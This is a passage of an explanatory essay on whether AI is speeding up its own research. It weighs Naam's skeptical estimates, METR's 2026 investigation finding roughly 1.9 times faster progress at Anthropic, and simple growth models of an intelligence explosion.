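In September 2026 Naam returned to the question in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which uses figures from AI companies and no longer relies on an assumed N². He argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 15% and 9% imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but the difference between them matters a great deal for how soon the loop might cross it.

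Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models finished real research tasks. They succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was no higher in July than its average since January. Naam compares this with an estimate of roughly four hours, 16 times as long, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's coding tasks. The estimate comes from a rule of thumb that converts index scores into time horizons.

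Naam is right that real research is messier than a benchmark, and he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. But the flat trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers choose which tasks to give a model and probably give harder ones to better models. That would hold the success rate down even as the models improve. The measure also counts only success without help, so a model that needs one correction during a four-hour task has failed, even though it may have saved a researcher most of that time.

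Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which the company's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but did none entirely on their own. He reads it as evidence that the models still need skilled people to direct them, which seems right. But self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full autonomy, because Burtsev's χ can be high with people involved at every stage, as long as they check and adopt the models' contributions quickly.

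Public tests cannot settle how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and argues that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. METR was already examining some of that evidence at Anthropic when Naam's essay appeared, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw data on training, computation and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence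 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the change, though this estimate is very uncertain. On these figures, other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI assistance would have raised it the rest of the way to 1.9 times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company. If the staff were even roughly right, most of their extra productivity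 did not speed up the development of models, for example because they had to wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's and rose over the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi infers that AI systems might fully automate their own development in less than a year. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so at least some well-informed people had been too cautious.

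METR itself gave several reasons to treat the 1.9 with care, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the deletions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

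Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, mentions other researchers who thought that Anthropic's progress came from spending on computers, which was growing even faster than capability. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of this objection, since a company can also spend more on experiments and on running its AI assistants. Ball also reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

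Even if the rate has doubled and AI is the main reason, this does not imply runaway growth. With quadratic difficulty and exponentially growing resources, the feedback raises the growth rate only once, by a factor of two. Cubic difficulty gives a speed-up of 1.5 times, and a difficulty of I^1.5 gives 3 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes all of these, though the comparison assumes that each point on the index represents a fixed percentage of research productivity. The early part of a runaway process could look the same as this one-time increase.

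According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas showed that each unit of progress in AI has cost more than the last, and they estimated that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This supports Naam's 2014 argument that smarter minds are ever harder to design. But the effort needed for each further doubling rises for every positive k, including k = 1/2, where growth runs away. Rising costs rule out an intelligence explosion only if they rise faster than the research that AI systems can contribute.

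METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion. To estimate the feedback properly, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and computation, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI systems. Companies could publish these figures without revealing how any particular method works.
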